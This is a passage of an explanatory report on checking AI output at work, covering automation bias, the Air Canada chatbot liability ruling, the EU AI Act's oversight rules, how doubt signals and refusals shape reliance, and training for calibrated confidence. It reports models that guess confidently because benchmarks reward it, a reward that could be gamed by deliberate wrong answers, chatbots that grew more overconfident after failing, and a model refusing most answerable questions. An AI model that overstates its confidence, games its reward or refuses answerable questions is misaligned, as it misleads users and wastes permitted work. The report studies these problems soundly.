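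In the main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, so handing over a task without checking lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. A worker who checks has to catch about 38% of the errors to do as well as they would by hand.

The worker's choice also depends on effort and on what success is worth to them. In the example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, so when accuracy falls by 10 points, the worker loses 1.4 units and the employer loses 2.6. A worker who is poor at spotting errors will do the task by hand if that takes less than 1.4 units of effort and will otherwise hand it over unchecked. Every such handover leaves the employer worse off, because it saves the employer at most 1.5 units.

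Huang and colleagues then let the worker misjudge the AI. If the worker believes the AI is right 70% of the time, which is five points too high, they expect to lose only 0.7 units by handing over a task. Someone whose task takes 1 unit of effort will then hand over all of it and not check the output, instead of doing it carefully by hand, and the share of correct results will fall from 75% to 65%. The switch is sudden because the worker's gain from delegation is proportional to how much they delegate, so their best choice is to delegate everything or nothing.

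If the worker instead believes the accuracy is 60%, handing the task over seems to lose 2.1 units, and more people keep working by hand. This prevents some harmful delegation, but it also stops some workers who are good at checking from using the AI profitably. Both kinds of misjudgment occur in practice, but the model suggests that a polished system, which people tend to overrate, will lead workers to check less.

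A real improvement in the AI can have the same effect as a false belief. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, the worker whose task takes 1 unit of effort also starts delegating without checking, and the share of correct results falls from 75% to 70%. Lack of time makes this worse because some workers can no longer do the task by hand or check the AI's work properly.

These results come from a model with rational workers and invented numbers. Huang and colleagues show how to fit it to real data using one clinician's 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With AI, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but this is weak evidence about clinicians in general because it comes from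 one person and a strict definition of success.

One possible remedy is to reward workers for checking that the employer can observe. In the model, this leads more workers to check and fewer to lower the quality of their work. In an office, though, staff could earn such a reward by clicking "approved" on every entry, so the employer would do better to reward them for correcting planted errors.

### Why few complaints do not mean few errors

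A manager who doesn't sample the output may judge accuracy by how often users complain. Potts and Sudhof (2026) provide evidence against this in *A paradox of AI fluency*. They use "fluency" to mean a user's skill with AI, such as refining a request or questioning an answer, not smooth writing. They analysed about 21,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, using other AI models to label each user's skill and any failures.

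The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled, but they also took on harder tasks. 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible in the conversation, for instance because the user objected, compared with 12% of the least skilled users' failures. The other failures were at least partly hidden, and some of those conversations seemed to end well even though the user left with a wrong answer.

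Among the least skilled users, about 3 conversations in 100 contained a visible failure. A manager who treated every other conversation as a success would put the success rate at 97%, when it was 76%. Complaints can also make the wrong department look worse, because a department that reports many errors may have staff who are better at finding them. The most skilled users had fewer than three times as many failures as the least skilled, but about 13 times as many visible ones.

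Part of this pattern comes from the definitions, because questioning an answer counts as a sign of skill and also makes a failure visible. AI models assigned the labels, and the systems in the conversations are old. The manager therefore can't correct a complaint count by multiplying it by eight, and still needs a random check like the one in the pilot.

### Who pays for an error

L in the rule should include losses that customers can recover from the firm. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said travellers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to a page saying the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund.

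In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot's answers, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

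The sum is small, but a chatbot can repeat the same error to many people. If 500 customers had relied on the same answer and each been owed the same damages, the total would have been about C$325,000. A firm that counts only the claims it receives will underestimate what it owes, since many customers won't spend over a year pursuing a few hundred dollars.

The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and Air Canada weakened its own case by not producing the contract terms it relied on. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, write that no reported South African case has tested the question, but they expect liability to fall on the company that deploys the chatbot. Buyers elsewhere would be prudent to assume the same when they estimate L. They may be able to recover some of the loss from the vendor, but only if the contract or local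 law allows it.

### What Article 14 asks for

The law may also set a minimum level of oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, include tools that sort job applications, mark exams or score people's credit. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to a system that only works out duty rates for an importer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some biometric identification systems, two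 competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

These duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 replaced the original deadline of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Delays in writing the technical standards were one reason for the postponement.

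Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not achieve much on its own. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A reviewer with two minutes per case can understand automation bias and still have no time to look anything up. Buyers who want reviewers to catch errors have to give them that time.

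### Choosing what to check

An organisation can combine several approaches:

| Approach | What speaks for it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything before use | It can catch errors of every kind | It costs the most, and rushed reviewers may approve by habit |
| Check a random sample | It gives a fair estimate of accuracy cheaply | Errors outside the sample get through |
| Check by severity | It puts the effort where errors cost most | Someone must know in advance which items are serious |
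| Check after the event | It causes no delay, and outcomes may reveal errors | It comes too late for losses that nobody can undo |

Under this rule, whether checking pays depends on the kind of work. If a mistake in a routine letter costs $20, a $20 check never pays, even if every letter has a mistake. If a mistake about an anti-dumping duty costs $10,000 and checkers catch 80% of them, the same check pays unless the system is more than 99.75% accurate. The importer could therefore check every shipment that might be subject to such a duty and leave most letters unchecked.

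A random sample is useful mainly for estimating the error rate in the remaining entries. Checking 100 of 1,000 entries costs $2,000. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, they should find about 2 if the system is 97% accurate and about 12 if it is 85% accurate. Finding 12 would show the manager that the 97% figure was wrong and that checking the other entries would save an average of $28 each.

Software that flags suspicious items can direct reviewers, but it should not replace the sample. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the main US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review. When it flagged all of them, the numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it could not detect some kinds of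 error. The same caution applies to using a model's own expressions of doubt to decide what to check.

Checking afterwards works best when the firm can still recover most of the loss. If the importer could recover half of the $400 by amending an entry later, a late check would save more than it costs only if the system's accuracy were below 87.5%. Air Canada noted its chatbot's mistake only after Moffatt had bought the tickets and flown.

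Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which two systems' accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At $20 a check, reviewing the first system's work would cost $1,920 more for every 1,000 items, which could outweigh a lower subscription price.

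### Relaxing the checks

Once checking has begun, a manager can apply the rule without knowing p or d separately, because (1 − p) × d is the share of checks that find and correct an error. Checking pays while that share exceeds c ÷ L, which is 5% for a $20 check and a $400 loss. At those figures, checking is worth continuing if reviewers correct an error in 12 of every 100 entries. If they correct an error in only 1 of every 100, the manager can consider checking less.

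A low share can also mean that reviewers are missing errors, so the manager should first plant some to see whether reviewers catch them. The manager also needs enough checks to rule out luck, as in the acceptance test. With a 5% threshold, 59 checks in a row without an error give 95% confidence that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, where an error wastes ten hours, a worker needs 352 error-free drafts before it is safe to stop checking. A firm can therefore relax checks for minor errors within weeks, but may never complete the thousands of error-free checks it would need to do the same for rare, serious ones.

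Each kind of work again needs its own count, which restarts when the vendor changes the model. Checks on a small random sample should continue indefinitely, because a manager who stops all checking won't find out whether the system has got worse.

Keeping full checks for too long also wastes money and time, and can introduce errors. At 99% accuracy, a $20 check prevents an average loss of $3.20, so checking 10,000 entries a year wastes $168,000. Given 1,000 entries containing 10 errors, reviewers who performed like the EduPanel experts would catch about 4 of the errors and object to 99 correct entries, some of which they might then make wrong. Lijo calculates that when experts review every output in the GDPval benchmark, review time limits GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times, however good its work is. An importer that stops checking routine letters can use those hours to look up duties where a mistake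 would cost it $10,000.

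## Wording doubt and warnings so that users act on them

An importer who checks only some of a system's duty rates could choose better if the system marked the answers most likely to be wrong. Products already signal doubt by showing a standing disclaimer under every answer, opening an answer with "I'm not sure, but...", giving a percentage, highlighting doubtful words, linking to sources or refusing to answer. A good signal makes people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. It should also prompt them to check answers without discouraging them from using a useful system.

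### What people did

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. In two of these groups, a random half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could consult other sources.

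When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, users' agreement with it fell from 81% to 75%, and their share of correct final answers rose from 64% to 73%. With impersonal wording, users agreed with the AI 78% of the time and got 68% of answers right, but those changes could be due to chance. People without the AI got 74% right, which is less surprising given how often the AI was wrong.

Two later experiments also used systems that were right half the time. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave medical questions to 192 graduates who did not work in medicine. Some saw no information about uncertainty. Others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, or the answer with words shaded darker red where the model had assigned them lower probability. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*,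 Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people general-knowledge questions. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to three sources.

The table compares each signal with plain answers in the same experiment. For the links, the plain answers had no explanation either.

| Signal | Agreement with wrong answers | Agreement with right answers | Checking | Trust or confidence |
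|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 67% → 52% | 89% → 90% | More web searches on doubted answers | Less willing to use the system |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 67% → 60% | 89% → 89% | No reliable change in searches | No reliable change |
| One overall score | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% | No reliable change | Less sure of their own answers |
| Scored reasoning steps | 52% → 52% | 83% → 82% | Fewer searches and opened links | Less sure of their own answers |
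| Shaded words | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Links to sources | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | 61% of people never opened a link | More sure of their own answers |

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Shading reliably raised agreement across right and wrong answers combined, from 67% to 73%, while the overall score and the diagram did not change it. None of the three made people's final answers more accurate. First-person doubt was associated with the largest drop in agreement with wrong answers, about 15 percentage points, and left agreement with right answers almost unchanged. The links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6.

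### A warning on every answer

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

| Answers that carry a warning | Right answers among them | Wrong answers among them | Chance that an answer with a warning is wrong | Chance that an answer without one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% | There are none |
| 500 chosen at random | 450 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones | 90 | 80 | 47% | 2% |

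A warning on every answer doesn't help users choose which answers to check, because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It could correct someone who thought the system never made mistakes, but many users already know that it does.

The evidence on standing disclaimers is mixed. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers despite the disclaimers on major products, but they also cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. Researchers have also tested ChatGPT's standard warning on medical students, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). None of the three experiments in the comparison of signals included a standing disclaimer, so they don't show how well one would have worked.

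Random doubt is no more informative than a warning on every answer, yet it improved people's answers in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment. This was possible because the system was wrong so often. When the AI was wrong, impersonal doubt raised the share of people who answered correctly from 33% to 48%. When the AI was right, it lowered that share from 95% to 83%. If people always reacted this way, doubt would do more good than harm only when:

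share of doubted answers that are right × 11.7 points < share that are wrong × 15.2 points

Expressing doubt improves people's answers if fewer than about 57% of the doubted answers are right, or about 70% when the doubt is in the first person. If the system were right 90% of the time, doubting its answers at random would therefore make people's answers worse. With the selective warnings in the table's last row, 53% of the marked answers are right, so doubt would help slightly. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, readers were likewise better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence.

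People who have to answer yes or no can act on doubt only by switching answers, but an importer can call a broker, so doubting a correct rate leads to a phone call rather than an error. At the earlier figures of $20 a check, $400 an error and an 80% catch rate, checking an answer with a selective warning would prevent an average loss of about $151, compared with about $8 for an answer without one. The importer should therefore check only the answers with warnings.

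### What the doubt is about

Seeing first-person doubt in some answers seems to have made people less likely to agree with wrong answers that expressed none. In the first-person group, 56% of people agreed with a wrong answer that came without doubt, compared with 67% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw any doubt.

People's explanations for the doubt fit this pattern. In the first-person group, 21% attributed it to the AI system's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, which more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People may have taken "I'm not sure" as a sign of a weakness in the system, and "It's not clear" as a sign that the particular question was difficult. This evidence is only suggestive, because each group had fewer than 100 people and Kim and colleagues did not test the difference. If the difference is real, it would help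 explain why only the first-person wording made people less willing to use the system (an average of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers).

Another problem was that the shading showed how probable each word was, while readers wanted to know whether the claim was true. A model can give "often" and "usually" similar probabilities while being right about the fact, and it can assign high probability to the words of a false claim. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers. Readers may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed, though the experiment did not test this.

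Villavicencio and colleagues got the other scores by asking the model how uncertain it was, then adjusted the step scores with a published method. They wanted to reflect current practice, in which models are often overconfident about wrong answers, so they did not select answers for which the scores were good. Like a disclaimer shown with every answer, a score that is high for both right and wrong answers does little to help users tell them apart.

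### Whether the reader can check

The diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking. People opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had summarised "all key information". People who saw the diagram did aim their searches better, searching for 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without outside sources, but those people were right only about as often as people who saw no scores. Like the consultants who challenged a model's analysis, they had more material from the source they were judging.

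Links give readers evidence beyond the answer itself. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, people who opened a link when the AI was wrong got 37% of those questions right, compared with 24% for people who had links but did not open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to irrelevant or invented pages could make a wrong answer look well supported without helping anyone correct it.

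Explanations counteracted the links by making people more likely to agree with wrong answers. People agreed with a wrong answer 68% of the time when it had links but no explanation, 77% when it had both, and 83% when it had an explanation but no links. Explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For right answers without links, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 71% to 28% when there was an explanation.

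Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which gave readers an unplanned warning. One answer had more than two thirds of South America's people living in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. But a reader can spot this kind of error without being an expert. An importer could likewise notice that a letter gives a duty rate of 6% but charges $1,600 on goods worth $10,000.

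A signal of doubt achieves little if people don't check the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which websites 199 people opened while answering six questions with help from a chatbot. Not counting other AI tools, 82 people opened websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Opening ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or mislead. People who consulted other AI tools did get more answers right.

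For a business, the instruction attached to a warning or expression of doubt matters as much as the wording. "Look up this rate in the official tariff before filing" gives a clerk a specific task. A firm can also require the check, so that it does not depend on the clerk's habits.

### What people take "85% confident" to mean

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 adults in the United States a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer appeared with no indicator, a high- or low-confidence label, a figure of 85% or 30%, source icons, or source icons and a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

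People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when they saw a high-confidence indicator, compared with 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. That is a small effect for such different messages. Whether the answer was right affected ratings about as much. Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted answers with confidence labels or source icons slightly more than answers with percentages. Once they knew, the type of indicator no longer made a reliable difference to trust.

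The experiment did not measure whether people agreed with the answers or checked them, so its results do not contradict the larger changes in behaviour that Kim and colleagues found. People also saw only one answer, so they had little chance to learn how reliable a label was. Trust fell further when a wrong answer came with a high-confidence indicator, so a vendor that overstates confidence risks losing users who discover the error.

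Eight interviews from the same research help explain why percentages may not work well. Some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Someone who believes that has less reason to check an answer marked "85%" than someone who expects 15 errors in 100 answers.

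A buyer can find out what a vendor's signal means by counting the wrong answers among those the system marks as doubtful and those it doesn't. If the system marks 30 of 200 test answers, and 12 of those 30 are wrong along with 8 of the other 170, then marked answers are wrong 40% of the time and unmarked ones about 5%. Staff can use those figures more easily than a percentage the vendor has not defined.

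### When a system refuses

Refusing to answer keeps people from accepting wrong answers, but it also withholds right ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of made-up facts when it did answer, but refused 57% of answerable questions.

In one experiment, 599 people each rated 18 responses, of which none, two or four were refusals. The refusals either gave no reason or said that the system had found too little relevant information or conflicting information. People rated wrong answers as less accurate than right ones but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when there were two refusals, but it made no reliable difference when there were four. A system that guesses can therefore score higher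 in a satisfaction survey than one that declines to answer.

Participants rated the AI's answers as equally accurate, and the AI as equally confident in them, whether or not it had refused other questions. In this experiment they were right not to treat refusals as a sign that the other answers were more reliable, because half of the answers were wrong in every group. A system that refused mainly the questions it would get wrong would be more reliable on the rest, but its users might not realise this unless someone told them.

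Nahar and colleagues found that refusals did not change people's overall rating of the system, which covered trust, competence and usefulness, except that people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated systems that refused lower. These people were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a vendor that cut refusals to please them would give more wrong answers to the people least able to spot them. The study did not measure whether people checked answers or acted on them. For an importer, "The papers don't give the tiles' country of origin" is a more useful refusal than "I am unable to answer that question", because a clerk then knows what to ask the supplier.

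### Doubt about a kind of task

Most of these signals apply to a single answer, and a clerk sees them only after the buyer has chosen the system and decided what work to give it. To make those decisions, the buyer needs a statement about a kind of task, such as "I am unreliable at classifying goods that fit two tariff codes."

The system in the earlier acceptance test got 96% of routine shipments and 70% of unusual ones right. With the same costs and catch rate as before, a check prevents an average loss of $12.80 on a routine shipment and $96 on an unusual one, so only the unusual ones are worth a $20 check. The importer can know this even if the system never marks an answer as doubtful.

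Within one kind of task, such a statement applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it has the same weakness as a standing disclaimer. If staff responded by rejecting every answer about unusual goods, they would discard the 70% that are right.

None of the experiments in this section gave people a statement like this, so they offer only indirect evidence about how buyers or staff would respond. The closest evidence comes from Yazan and colleagues, who asked people after each question how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. People who thought a question was harder agreed with the chatbot less often. For each standard deviation of perceived difficulty, the odds of agreement were about 79% lower when the chatbot was right and 85% lower when it was wrong. But people gave these ratings after answering, and some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's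 answer. If believing a question was hard for the chatbot did cause people to disagree with it, telling staff that a system is weak at a task could reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

People also have their own beliefs about which tasks a system can do. Warren and colleagues' participants rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening or physics answers, regardless of the indicator. Such beliefs can be wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants were poor at predicting which maths problems ChatGPT would fail. A statement about a task would help most where it replaced such a guess with a measured error rate.

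An accuracy figure should apply to one kind of task. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that telling people a system's accuracy can make them rely on it more. If an importer tells staff only that the system is "93% accurate", and that is the accuracy expected across its usual mix of work, staff may be encouraged to trust it on unusual goods too.

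A buyer can base warnings on the results of its acceptance test, even if the system cannot describe its own limits. The importer could display a notice whenever a clerk starts work on returned goods or a product that fits two codes: "This system got 15 of 50 unusual shipments wrong in our test. Send this one to the broker." To test this, researchers could show some managers the notice and others doubt marks on individual answers, then compare which tasks each group gave the system and how many errors reached customs.

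## Training models to state their limits: methods, and the case for and against

The importer can post a notice about unusual shipments only because it has tested the system on them, and many buyers never run such a test. Those buyers would benefit if the system indicated when it was likely to be wrong. Developers can train models to do this, but much of the usual training has the opposite effect.

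### Why training produces an assured tone

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using a huge collection of documents. They then adjust its behaviour, partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

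*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings teaches models to sound knowledgeable, because raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty. The paper offers no measurements, but earlier experiments support parts of the argument. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with added words of certainty 0.82. Hedged statements scored lower still. Human raters did not favour words of certainty either, but they did avoid hedges. A model trained on such choices would learn to leave out doubt more than to add words of certainty.

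Reward models also favor stated confidence itself. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested them on identical answers with different confidence scores attached. The models consistently rated the version with the higher confidence score more highly, whether or not the answer was good. Reward models can also favor polish more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Across all the features tested, they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases.

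For mathematics, code and other work that software can check, developers can reward correct answers instead of the answers raters prefer. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer therefore scores the same as "I don't know", so the model earns more reward on average by guessing.

Tests of finished models have the same flaw, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One declines the other 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 right. The guesser scores 76 and the careful model 70, even though the guesser gave 24 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below an answer with invented facts.

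Some errors start earlier, in the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training documents appear only once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the documents contain no mistakes. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so there is no pattern to learn. But a model can still decline to name a date, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are avoidable.

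### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right:

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 only when p is greater than t. Here is what happens to a model with a 60% chance of being right:

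| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The paper's text gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

A buyer can work out a threshold from its own costs. Suppose that after an "I don't know" the importer pays a broker $20 for the right rate, and that a wrong rate costs $400. Answering is then cheaper only if the chance of error is below 20/400, or 5%, so t is 0.95 and the matching penalty is 19 points.

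Kalai and colleagues want each test to state its threshold. Otherwise, a model tuned for a strict test would decline to answer too often on a lenient one, whereas a model that could read the threshold might do best on both. They also want thresholds in the mainstream benchmarks, since one extra test of honesty would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. *Nature* published a version of the argument in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

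The proposal works only if models adjust to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises a case study by Kalai's team in which four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 would still have scored higher by declining every question.

Moon's own experiments used 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, these declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold. A buyer therefore can't assume that a system that declines many questions is weighing the risk of error, since it may only be reacting to the wording of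 its instructions.

After one of these models was trained on the rule with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words. A version trained on four thresholds was more consistent, though the request for short replies disrupted its behavior too.

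Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. Each model judged whether its own answer was true, and Moon converted these judgments into probabilities using questions with known answers. Software then withheld any answer whose probability didn't exceed the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. At 0.9, it released only 4%, and 89% of those were right. But when the known answers came from a different collection of trivia questions, the result at 0.75 was worse than declining everything. A vendor that filters answers this way should therefore set up the filter with questions like the buyer's.

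These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and, when forced to answer, got only 35% to 61% of the questions right. The case study suggests that larger commercial models may follow thresholds better.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Another remedy changes the reward during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and states its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

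reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established way of grading forecasts.

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it states 60%, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 100%, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20. Understating doesn't pay either, since stating 40% earns an average of 0.32. With accuracy p, the general formula simplifies to:

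average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true accuracy. Because of the p² term, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were for calibration alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that some earlier methods had this weakness.

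They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed necessary paragraphs from many of the questions, so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They then compared RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. In the table, calibration error and discrimination mean the same as in Steyvers and colleagues' study of readers, and guessing would again score 0.5 on discrimination.

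| Test | Measure | Ordinary training | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question | Answers correct | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Same kind of question | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Same kind of question | Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets of questions | Answers correct | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other sets of questions | Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets of questions | Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.68 |

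The ordinary model was wrong on 37% of the familiar questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence did not help identify the errors. RLCR made the stated confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing the reward, lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

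### Whether calibration carries over to new tasks

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is less than half the ordinary model's, but still large for a buyer. An answer marked "80% sure" might be right only about 60% of the time. Damani and colleagues describe calibration on new tasks as often poor in absolute terms, and found that the model could still express high confidence in two contradictory answers.

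Training that improves calibration can also reduce accuracy. Among the models the researchers trained on mathematics, one was first trained on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It had the lowest calibration error on other subjects, 0.18, but answered only 43.8% of the questions in those subjects correctly, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. An importer would probably prefer the more accurate system and a broker to check its answers.

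Work from 2026 has improved on RLCR without removing the difficulty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) introduces DCPO and reports better calibration, with accuracy maintained or improved, in models of different sizes from two families. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a preparatory stage to such methods. Adding this stage to DCPO raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.619 to 0.976 on mathematical tasks, but only from 0.548 to 0.643 on general reasoning. The paper also discusses how models' confidence figures tend to bunch around a few values, which makes them less informative.

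A customs vendor that advertises a "calibrated" model may therefore have checked the calibration only on mathematics or trivia. The importer should also check the calibration on its own shipments.

### What models can report about themselves

In RLCR, the model states its confidence in an answer it has just worked out. A buyer deciding which tasks to give a model needs a prediction before the work starts, and models are harder to train to do this. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. Without a separate first stage of training for the early estimates, they collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered.

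Chatbots have also failed to correct their self-estimates after doing badly. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon study of people and four chatbots. Tasks included answering trivia questions, predicting football games and Academy Awards, and identifying sketches in a game like Pictionary. Both groups tended to expect higher scores than they got. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates somewhat. Someone who had predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically then guess 16. The chatbots did not lower theirs and, if anything, became more overconfident.

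The worst case was Google's Gemini on the sketches. It predicted 10.03 right out of 20 on average, got 0.93, and then estimated that it had got 14.40. The data came from two years of successive models, all now old, so Gemini's failure at this game is weak evidence about its successors. People also know roughly how a round of Pictionary went, whereas a chatbot that isn't told its results has to judge them from its own answers.

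In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did give models their results. Each model received nine offers of programming work, one after another. It could decline an offer, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure, the same bet as Kalai and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. The researchers chose tasks that the model had an even chance of completing, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average.

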